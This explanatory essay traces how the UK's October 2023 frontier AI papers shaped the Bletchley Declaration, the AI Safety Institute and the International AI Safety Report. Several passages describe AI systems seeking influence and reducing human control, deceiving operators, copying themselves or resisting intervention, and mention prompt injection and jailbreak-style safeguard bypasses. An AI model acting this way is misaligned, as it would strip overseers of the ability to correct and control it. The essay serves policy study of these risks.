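# How the UK's October 2023 frontier AI papers shaped the AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report

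## Authors, scope and main claims of the October 2023 papers

In late October 2023 the UK government published three papers on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. They were background reading for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risk, and that month the UK founded the AI Safety Institute, a state body to test AI models. The International AI Safety Report followed, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This later work covers much of the same ground as the papers, but it is harder to say how much the papers influenced it, because the government had settled some of the shared ideas before the papers came out and Bengio had reviewed one of the three.

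### Why the UK called a summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023. The UK government's press release that day, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the speed of AI development as the main reason. It also cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of leading experts had compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the government had already put £100 million into an expert taskforce on safe AI. The press release also appealed to national interest, advertising a British AI sector worth £3.7 billion to the economy and presenting departure from the EU as an advantage in responding quickly to the technology.

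On 4 September the UK government set five objectives for the summit. The papers most directly served the first, "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said on 26 October that countries did not yet have this understanding and could not work together on the risks without it.

### The three papers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the main October 2023 paper, *Frontier AI*. Its full title is "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" on the web and *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* in the PDF. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and looks ahead to 2030. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covers AI that creates text, images and other content. It leaves out military uses and lists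 no author.

The government's website dates the publication to 25 October 2023, but the text of the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech. The government presented the papers as material for discussion and stated on the publication page that they do not represent government policy. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, nonetheless called the UK the first country to summarise these risks formally, so the papers had more standing than an ordinary consultants' report.

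### What counts as frontier AI

All three papers define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Narrow systems, by contrast, do only one task or a few, such as playing chess. In October 2023 frontier AI meant mainly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. DSIT added that future frontier systems might use other technology.

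The definition has no fixed threshold, so what it covers changes whenever a better model appears. GO-Science was not quite consistent about whether any existing model met it. In one paragraph of Annex A it counted the large models of 2023 as frontier AI, and in another it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition".

The wording of the definition was also a month older than the papers. DSIT cited as its source the UK government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September. A later text that uses "frontier AI" in this sense may therefore have taken the phrase from the summit preparations rather than from the papers.

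DSIT left powerful narrow systems out of the main paper because they cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks as a frontier model. Its examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the image generator DALL·E 3. DSIT did not claim that narrow AI is harmless, and the summit's remit included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The main paper also discusses AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold2, in its passage on biology. A general model can give instructions to a specialised tool like this, making it easier for people to use.

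### The main paper's argument

DSIT begins its argument by attributing progress to developers training their models with more computing power ("compute"), more data and better algorithms. According to the main paper, training compute had grown 55 million-fold in a decade and the amount of training data was growing by more than 50% a year. Each year, better algorithms also roughly halved the compute needed for a given result. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that let developers estimate how well a model will predict the next word, based on the amount of compute and data they plan to use. Models that are better at this also tend to be better at many useful tasks.

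From this DSIT concluded that rapid progress would probably continue for several years, and that a shortage of any single input was unlikely to stop it. It did see a possible limit after 2030. Spending on compute was roughly tripling every year. If the reported $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, tripled for seven more years, one training run would cost about $110 billion. (DSIT's own footnote has $150 billion, which is more than the stated growth rate gives.)

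Some improvements need far less computing power. Once a model has been trained, people can get more out of it with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or a "scaffold", a program that has the model write a plan and then carry it out step by step. A model plus a scaffold makes an agent, a system that takes a long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Because these additions need so little computing power, anyone with access to the model can try them, and it may then do things that its developer never saw before release.

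Scaling laws forecast average performance well, but DSIT thought nobody could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model would have. Some skills had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. DSIT acknowledged that other researchers disputed this interpretation, but its point does not depend on who is right. Models had surprised their own developers many times, and users often discovered the new capabilities.

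If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, they have to test it. An evaluation is a systematic test of an AI system's safety-relevant capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers might ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record whether it refuses and, if not, how useful its help would be. DSIT cited an evaluation by ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, which built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them open-ended tasks. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires.

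DSIT described safety testing as "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". Developers could try to look inside a model, but a model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to ideas people recognise, and researchers had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of much smaller models. Alternatively, developers could observe how a model responds to chosen inputs, but no set of inputs covers every situation in which the model will be used.

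Companies also had weak incentives to do better. DSIT compared them to a firm that emits carbon, which has too little reason to prevent the damage because it does not bear the full cost. Competition could make this worse, since a developer that adopts strict safety standards on its own may fall behind its rivals.

DSIT concluded that more research was necessary and that countries should build a shared understanding of the risks, which it grouped as societal harms, misuse and loss of control. This conclusion is mild given its premises. Economists who find a cost that falls on outsiders usually go on to discuss taxes, liability or regulation, and DSIT's reasoning does not rule those out. The main paper does not go on to discuss them, which fits Sunak's position that week: "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

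Some steps are better supported than others. DSIT had measurements of the growth in compute and data, and the lack of testing standards was obvious. It was more tentative about incentives, writing that they "may" be insufficient and citing concern about a race between developers more than evidence of one. It also acknowledged that it focused on evidence for risks and that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated.

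### AI as the papers found it

The papers also record what AI could do in 2023. The best models wrote working code, scored highly in many school and undergraduate exams and summarised long documents. They also stated falsehoods with confidence and became less reliable on tasks with many steps. DSIT wrote that agents "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct". GO-Science reported the same problem with AutoGPT, the best-known agent of the time. The claim that AutoGPT had built an app by itself came from an unverified blog, and other users found that it kept repeating the same questions and answers.

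Since the October 2023 papers, frontier models have become able to complete much longer software tasks on their own. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, cites METR's figures for the length of task that models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the estimated time a human expert would need. METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find the length at which its chance of success is 50%. The figures cover only software work, and a 50% success rate is well short of what most employers would accept.

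### How each paper was made

Eight outside experts reviewed the main paper:

- Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour
- Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a critic of inflated claims about AI
- William Isaac of Google DeepMind
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals
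- Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face
- Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute
- John McDermid, a professor of safety engineering at the University of York

DSIT stated that the people named in the acknowledgements had "only provided comments for consideration" and that the text did not represent their views. The acknowledgements do not record what any of them asked DSIT to change. Bengio's inclusion is good evidence that he knew the paper before he took on the international report, but weak evidence that he agreed with it.

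Annex A drew on a wider range of sources, combining desk research with advice from more than 50 experts. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and McDermid, who contributed to two of the three papers. GO-Science did the research between April and September 2023, starting about two months before Sunak announced the summit. Seven of the people it thanked worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. GO-Science warned that many of the experts who thought human-level general AI was near had a commercial interest in it, and that outside researchers generally could not examine the models. Like DSIT, it noted that the experts did not necessarily share the views in the paper.

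Officials based Annex B on new and existing research, expert opinion, open sources and intelligence assessments. Sunak said the publications included "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", which goes further than the annex's description of intelligence as one of several sources. The public cannot check the intelligence assessments. The annex's central judgement was that, up to 2025, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

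### What followed

- **1 November 2023:** 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration (the Declaration), which the UK government (2023) announces the same day.
- **2 November 2023:** The UK publishes its own account of the meeting, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).
- **November 2023:** The UK founds the AI Safety Institute (the Institute) and explains its purpose in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The Institute has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.
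- **May 2024:** Bengio and colleagues publish the interim report, a first version of the international report.
- **29 January 2025:** The full report appears, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the work of 100 experts. Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* (2025) covers it that day.
- **28 April 2025:** The government adds an Annex C to the October 2023 papers. This is the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), a fuller version of the scenarios in Annex A, with a date of January 2024 on its cover.
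- **February 2026:** The Institute publishes the second edition, the 2026 report, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* summarises.

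## From the papers to the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Safety Institute

When the government founded the Institute, it cited the main paper for the risks the new body would study. No similar citation connects the paper to the Declaration, whose text the UK was already negotiating before the paper came out. Officials had made important choices about both the Institute and the Declaration earlier in 2023, so the dates matter as much as the wording in judging the paper's influence.

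### The Declaration and the main paper compared

The Declaration covers much the same ground as the main paper. On most points where the two differ, the Declaration is closer to the government's introduction to the summit, published on 25 September.

| | Summit introduction, 25 September | Main paper, 25 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Models that "match or exceed" the most advanced of the day | Same wording | Nearly the same wording |
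| Narrow AI | Included if dangerous | Left out, apart from a passage on biology | Included if it could cause harm |
| Risks at the frontier | Misuse, loss of control | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control | Misuse, "issues of control", amplified risks such as disinformation |
| Bias | Left to other forums | A risk of frontier AI | A problem of AI in general |
| Worst harm mentioned | Loss of life | Permanent and catastrophic loss of control | "Catastrophic" harm |
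| Disagreement among experts | Not mentioned | Mentioned repeatedly | Not mentioned |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) added to the definition of frontier AI any "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". DSIT had left such systems out of the main paper, but they were part of the summit's scope from the start. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government explained that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that general models might use narrow ones as tools. That page's update log lists later changes to events, dates and attendees, but none to the scope.

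The rest of the definition goes back further, to July 2023, when four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this was a moving target and let existing models escape regulation. The British version covers models that "match or exceed" those capabilities, which meets half of Strait's objection by including the best models of the day, but the threshold still rises as models improve. Officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from companies and civil society, and in Annex A the UK government (2023) referred to "the government's chosen definition".

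The signatories named two sources of substantial risk at the frontier, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. The Declaration covers fairness, bias and privacy in an earlier paragraph about AI in general, following the division officials had made in September. In the main paper, by contrast, the UK government gave societal harms their own heading and discussed bias in recruitment, lending and healthcare. DSIT described discrimination by a model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system is behaving in ways its developers did not intend. On that reasoning, bias would belong in the Declaration's paragraph on the frontier. The Declaration does not mention job losses, which also had a section in the main paper.

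Disinformation is the part of the Declaration most likely to have come from the main paper. In September officials had listed misinformation among the wider problems they would leave to other forums. DSIT then made deliberate disinformation one of its three examples of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The Declaration has a very similar trio of cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. But any of the governments involved could have asked for disinformation to be included. Several people at the summit were worried about AI interfering with elections, and would have been even without the British paper.

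The Declaration is blunter than the main paper about the gravity of the risks. The signatories agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". DSIT had also used "catastrophic", mainly about loss of control, but cautioned that experts disagreed and that many of them thought the likelihood very low. The Declaration omitted these caveats, including DSIT's description of catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

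One reason for the omission is that the sentence says only that there is potential for harm, and it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so a government could sign it without taking a view on loss of control. Another is that governments negotiating a joint statement have little reason to record arguments among outside experts. Still, someone who read only the Declaration would not learn that there was a controversy, although Sunak had acknowledged "a real debate" in his speech six days earlier.

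### A draft from before the papers

The "catastrophic" sentence was in the draft declaration before the main paper came out. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg article, describes a draft dated 16 October that had gone to the countries attending. The draft already mentioned the potential for "significant, even catastrophic, harm", dangerous narrow AI, misuse and problems of control. Accompanying documents proposed an annual report on the state of the science. Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, the day the main paper was officially published. If they kept to that schedule, other delegations had no time to read the published paper and ask for changes.

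According to Milligan and Deutsch, the draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". DSIT used almost the same words in the main paper. One of these British texts probably borrowed from the other, or both borrowed from an earlier one, so an unpublished version of the main paper may have shaped the draft.

The negotiators removed the phrase. The text the UK government published has the vaguer "unintended issues of control" instead, and doesn't suggest that AI systems might seek anything. The negotiators also changed the draft's "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities". Both changes moved the text away from the main paper where the draft had been closest to it. The negotiators also added that the capabilities of frontier AI are "hard to predict", which is a central claim of the main paper, but officials had already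 made it in the summit introduction.

*AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of eight roundtable discussions from the summit's first day, echoes the papers more clearly. Its entry on loss of control states that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, the same phrase GO-Science had used in Annex A. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion, but the UK published the summary, so the wording may have come from British officials rather than the delegates. The entry goes further than the main paper by raising the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier AI development.

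The UK government recorded little about how delegates received the papers. In the Chair's Summary, it called the main paper "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks and recorded no reaction to it. It did report that participants "welcomed" *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to safety practices for AI developers that it had published on 27 October, and "the detailed precedent it established". Participants also discussed the safety policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which came out on the same day as the guide. The main paper described risks, while the guide and the policies dealt with what companies should do about them, so delegates understandably had more to say about the guide and the policies.

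### The dispute over the summit's focus

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Its coordinators were Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

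The signatories objected to what they described as a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks and dominated by the companies building the systems. They wanted to discuss harms that were already happening: employers using algorithms to fire people, lenders profiling applicants unfairly by identity or postcode, and authorities using discredited software to predict crime. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

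The UK government had set out its position on the agenda in the summit introduction, five weeks before the letter. It wrote that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought that existing international processes and each country's own policies could address them best. It mentioned work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and its own plans for AI regulation. It wanted a small meeting of about 100 people to keep the discussion focused. Other groups could contribute through workshops beforehand, at the Royal Society and elsewhere.

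This division of labour is reasonable if the other forums do their share. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the guest list, because a workshop in October was no substitute for attending the summit at Bletchley. It also does not resolve a concern that Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group raised alongside the letter. Burke said that British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

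The objection to the agenda applies more to the summit's scope than to the main paper, in which DSIT wrote at length about bias. Societal harms also had their own roundtable, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford. The UK government's summary of it borrows a term from the debate about extinction risk, calling these harms "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants disagreed over which risks should come first, but according to the UK government they recognised that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing ones. The Declaration's paragraph on bias and privacy is unlikely to have been a concession to the letter, since the planned date for finishing the text was five days before the letter appeared.

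### The Institute's founding paper

The main paper influenced the Institute much more clearly. In the founding paper, the UK government wrote that advanced AI posed significant risks, "as detailed in" the main paper, and summarised them under DSIT's three headings of misuse, societal harms and loss of control. It also reused some of the main paper's examples, including chatbots that promote "skewed or radical views". However, it referred to the summit when describing the Institute's scope, which covered general-purpose models and narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

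The Institute started with three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching safety, and helping governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information. Officials thought it could act as a trusted intermediary, because competition law and concerns about intellectual property can stop companies from sharing what they know with each other.

Officials chose four priorities for the early evaluations. One was "dual-use capabilities", which are abilities that can serve good or harmful ends, such as knowledge of chemistry. This priority corresponds to the main paper's section on misuse. The Institute would measure how far a model could help people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run large disinformation campaigns. Under "societal impacts", it would study bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy, partly by collecting usage data and incident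 reports after a model's release. This covers most of what DSIT had called societal harms but omits the labour market, although Donelan mentioned jobs in the foreword.

"System safety and security" follows from DSIT's account of why frontier AI is hard to make safe, though it is not one of the three kinds of risk in the main paper. DSIT reported there that users could often get past a model's safeguards with simple prompts, and that developers would need to invest far more in security to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. The Institute planned to attack complete AI systems and to examine individual safeguards in more detail.

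For "loss of control", the Institute would test whether a model could deceive the people operating it, copy itself without help, or adapt to human attempts to intervene. DSIT had discussed similar abilities as early signs of danger. It had also described a slower loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until they can no longer easily take them back. The Institute's four priorities do not include this slower process. Tests of a single model would hardly detect it, because it depends on how many organisations rely on AI and for what.

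The Institute was also a response to DSIT's complaint that safety testing lacked standards. In the founding paper, the UK government repeated the complaint in milder form, writing that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency" and that outsiders could not verify the results of tests inside companies. The government planned research on evaluation itself, including on why testers underestimate what a system can do, a problem that has its own section in DSIT's main paper.

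The government gave the new Institute funding but little power. On top of the £100 million for the Institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, it promised the Institute the equivalent of the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued. The Institute would also have priority access to a national network of AI computers, a £300 million project according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

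The Institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations depend on the leading companies' voluntary pledges to give access to their models. This is a limited remedy for the weak incentives DSIT had described, since a bad test result changes little unless somebody acts on it. The government hoped that the evaluations would give early warning and lead to better decisions. Some participants at the summit told the UK government that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation.

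### The taskforce that came before the papers

The founding paper's citation shows how the government justified the Institute, but not that the main paper led the government to create it. Sunak and Donelan had announced the taskforce in April 2023, and the UK government called the Institute "an evolution" of it. The taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first team and continued their evaluations. Ian Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board stayed too. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in the public sector, remained with DSIT. When the Institute launched on 2 November, the UK government could claim to have spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models.

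Sunak announced the Institute on 26 October, one day after the papers' official publication date, in the speech in which he presented them to the public. Planning for the Institute must therefore have begun before the papers were published. Sunak called them "a stark warning" and offered the Institute as part of the response, but his reasons for creating it did not depend on them. He said that only the companies themselves were testing their models and that they should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

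The most likely explanation is that DSIT had formed a view of the problem by the summer of 2023 and then expressed it in the summit's scope, the main paper and the Institute. The main paper would still have been useful to the Institute because it gave officials a published list of risks to cite. Drafts of the paper may have had more influence inside the government than the published version had outside it, but the public record is not enough to establish this.

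### The Institute since 2023

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the Institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the Institute's work would not change, but its stated scope did. Its planned evaluations had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and Sunak had promised that it would explore "social harms like bias and misinformation".

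By December 2025 the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. The research agenda it published that year covered cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people. It also covered safeguards and methods for keeping AI systems aligned and under control.

The Institute has expanded its work on three of the original four priorities: dual-use capabilities, system safety and security, and loss of control. It still studies some societal impacts, including persuasion, emotional dependence and the effects of wide adoption, but no longer focuses on bias. In that respect, it has moved away from the main paper's three headings and closer to the two risks that officials chose in September 2023 for the summit.

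## Risk categories in the 2023 papers and in the International AI Safety Report

The Institute tests models and hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The report covers mostly the same topics as the October 2023 papers at far greater length, but its risk categories have been different from the start. Even so, parts of the first edition resemble the main paper too closely to be a coincidence.

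### Mandate and contributors

The chair of the summit announced the report on 2 November 2023. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the title of the official statement described it as a "State of the Science" report on the "Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI", which is nearly the same as the main paper's title. But the published paper cannot have prompted the project, because the UK had proposed an annual report of this kind to other governments while the Declaration was still in draft.

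In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the UK's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" had been important to him. The writers decide the content and do not recommend policies. Governments nominate a panel of experts, who comment on the drafts. The Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The UK holds the copyright.

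Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report and 96 to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), though the government's announcement rounded the latter figure up to 100. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors. The UK government also published a shorter update in October 2025, between the two full editions.

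Four of the main paper's eight reviewers worked on the interim report: Bengio as chair, and Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers. Christiano then joined the US AI Safety Institute and does not appear in later editions. McDermid and Narayanan have advised on all three editions. Geoffrey Hinton, who had advised GO-Science on Annex A, became a senior adviser for the 2025 report.

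The papers and the report were also linked through the government. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, was the British member of the interim report's panel, and her office had written Annex A. Her successor on the panel, Chris Johnson, was chief scientific adviser at DSIT, which had written the main paper. But none of the main paper's reviewers were in the interim report's writing group, and advisers usually comment on a structure that someone else has chosen. McLean may have had more say over the categories, because the panel helped shape the report's scope before the writers had a full draft.

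### Borrowed wording in the interim report

The International AI Safety Report credits the summit, rather than the October 2023 papers, as its origin. The 2026 report quotes the Declaration when it sets out its scope. The clearest sign that anyone used the main paper is in the wording of the interim report.

The introductions to the main paper and the interim report both begin by saying that "we are in the midst of a technological revolution" that will change how people live, work and relate to one another. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had written almost the same thing years earlier, so that sentence alone is weak evidence of a link between the two documents. But the next sentences are also similar. In the main paper, the UK government wrote that AI "promises to transform nearly every aspect of our economy and society". The interim report says that AI "promises to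 transform many aspects of our society and economy".

DSIT's paper and the interim report also share some structure. Both have a section on "dual use science risks". DSIT used the term "cross cutting risk factors" for technical and social conditions that make several risks worse, and the interim report uses the same term, dividing the factors into technical and societal ones. Both texts give recruitment, lending and healthcare as the areas where biased AI could do the most damage.

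Any one of these similarities could have come from a common source, but together they suggest that somebody drafting the interim report worked from the main paper. By the 2025 report, "dual use science risks" had become "biological and chemical attacks", and the cross-cutting factors had been renamed and moved to the chapter on risk management.

### The categories compared

The International AI Safety Report has used three categories since its interim version: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The table groups the headings of all five texts under these categories and adds a row for conditions that make several risks worse. DSIT's own categories are in italics.

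| | Main paper | Annex A | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | *Misuse*: dual-use science, cyberattacks, disinformation | New capabilities for a malicious actor | Fake content, disinformation, cyber offence, dual-use science | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
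| Malfunctions | *Loss of control*; bias, under *societal harms* | Misapplication by a non-malicious actor; poor performance, such as biased decisions; unintended outcomes when AI systems interact; loss of human control | Product functionality, bias, loss of control | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | *Societal harms*: information environment, labour market | Interactions with society, politics and the economy; overreliance; public concern that reduces the benefits | Labour market, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | The same six | Labour market, human autonomy |
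| Conditions that worsen several risks | *Cross-cutting factors*: safe design, evaluation, tracking of use, standards, incentives, market concentration | No category | Cross-cutting technical and societal factors | Technical and societal challenges, under risk management | Technical and institutional challenges, under risk management |

DSIT's three headings classify risks by different criteria. "Misuse" refers to somebody's intentions, "societal harms" to who suffers, and "loss of control" to a possible outcome. This separated related problems. For example, DSIT put false information under misuse if somebody meant to spread it, and otherwise under societal harms. Some risks also fit more than one heading. A terrorist who instructed an AI system to escape human control would fit under both misuse and loss of control.

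The later categories depend on how the harm comes about. A chatbot recommending a toxic substance as medicine, one of DSIT's examples of a societal harm, is a malfunction in the later scheme. It would be malicious use if somebody had set up the chatbot to poison people. If hospitals everywhere relied on the same faulty model, the resulting disruption would be a systemic risk. The distinction is useful to policymakers because safeguards against criminals will not stop a model from making mistakes, and fixing one model will do little about a society's dependence on AI.

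Bengio and colleagues describe the categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some of their examples fit more than one. They discuss "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions on a website to hijack somebody else's AI agent, in a box within the section on reliability. They also treat deliberate attempts to make AI undermine human control as part of a malfunction.

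### Is Annex A the closer ancestor?

In Annex A, the UK government sorted future risks into eight categories. Seven of them describe how harm could arise, and all seven fit within the International AI Safety Report's categories. For example, "misapplication by a non-malicious actor" closely resembles a risk described in the interim report, that people who misunderstand a product will use it for unsuitable purposes. Unintended outcomes from interactions between AI systems reappear in the 2026 report as failures of "multi-agent" systems, where an error by one agent can spread to others.

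The exception is GO-Science's last category, the possibility that public concern about AI will prevent people from enjoying its benefits. DSIT similarly called a loss of trust in the technology the "overarching risk". The International AI Safety Report has never treated this as a separate risk, although it mentions that harm from AI can erode trust and slow adoption.

Annex A is therefore closer to the later scheme in principle, while the main paper is closer to the interim report in wording. Bengio's team may have taken its categories from Annex A and some of its language from the main paper, but it could have arrived at the categories without Annex A. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already proposed dividing AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which is nearly the same scheme. GO-Science and Bengio's team could both have drawn on that work, or on the many discussions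 that followed it. The borrowed sentences are better evidence of influence because two groups are much less likely to arrive at them independently.

### Loss of control

Besides the gradual handover of decisions to AI, DSIT described a second way of losing control, in which AI systems actively take it away from people. DSIT said a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. For the result to be catastrophic, it would also need power over something important, such as military or financial systems.

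Loss of control no longer has its own category, but its section is the longest of the eight on individual risks in the 2026 report. The definition is now stricter. The 2024 report described a society that can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm. The 2026 definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Bengio and colleagues say such an outcome requires AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The first two conditions are DSIT's requirements in slightly different words. The third expands on DSIT's point about military and financial systems to cover how critical the AI's surroundings are, what resources it can access and what it is permitted to do. This part of the main paper's analysis has lasted well, although DSIT was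 summarising published research that Bengio's teams could have consulted directly.

The International AI Safety Report calls the gradual handover of decisions to AI "passive" loss of control. A footnote excludes it from the report's treatment of loss of control and refers readers to the section on human autonomy, which covers some similar scenarios. The evidence in that section is mostly about individuals. In one study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

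DSIT was worried about a whole economy becoming dependent on AI. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that weaker decision-making skills could make it harder for people to oversee AI in critical sectors, but describes such society-wide effects as "highly speculative". That caution is reasonable given the evidence, but it means that one of DSIT's two routes to a catastrophe has no full section in the report.

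### Bias

DSIT's paper classed bias as a societal harm, while the interim report classed it as a malfunction. Both October 2023 papers had already described bias in terms close to the interim report's. DSIT's paper called discrimination by a model a kind of alignment problem, and GO-Science's used biased decisions as its example of poor performance.

The main paper already contained much of the technical explanation of bias. Models learn stereotypes from their training data, and removing details such as race or gender doesn't solve this because a model can infer them from names and locations. Bengio's team emphasised that the data mostly represents Western cultures. The 2025 report added political opinion to the list of biases, reported new evidence of subtler forms of discrimination, and warned that reducing bias can conflict with accuracy or privacy.

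The 2026 report has no section on bias and mentions it only in passing, for example in its discussion of inaccurate medical information. The report thus returns to the position British officials took in September 2023, when they left bias to other forums while planning the summit. The Institute had dropped its own focus on bias a year before the 2026 report, but the timing does not show that the Institute influenced the report, whose writers had full discretion over its content.

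### Market concentration

Market concentration also ended up in a category close to its original one. DSIT treated it as a cross-cutting factor. Training a frontier model is so expensive that small companies struggle to compete, and a leading company can extend its advantage by collecting data from its users. DSIT feared this would reduce innovation and consumer choice, and could contribute to surveillance and weaken democratic norms.

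GO-Science was more concerned about technical failure. Annex A noted that a market with a few closed models might offer criminals fewer opportunities, but that a fault in one model could spread to everything built on it. GO-Science also described a possible route to catastrophe in which one company's model comes to control several essential systems, creating a "single point of failure".

The interim report and the 2025 report classed "market concentration and single points of failure" as a systemic risk. Bengio's team gave the example of banks and hospitals that all use the same few AI systems and could fail at the same time because of one bug. The 2026 report still contains this argument, but as one of the challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. DSIT gave market concentration almost the same role in 2023, although the emphasis is now on shared technical faults more than on the power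 of large companies.

### What the later editions added

The interim report introduced separate sections on the environment, copyright, privacy and the global AI divide (the concentration of AI development in a few Western countries and China). Most of these subjects had come up before. GO-Science had briefly mentioned AI's energy needs and the disputes over intellectual property in training data. By 2025 the longest section on any risk was the one on the environment, which covered energy, water and raw materials.

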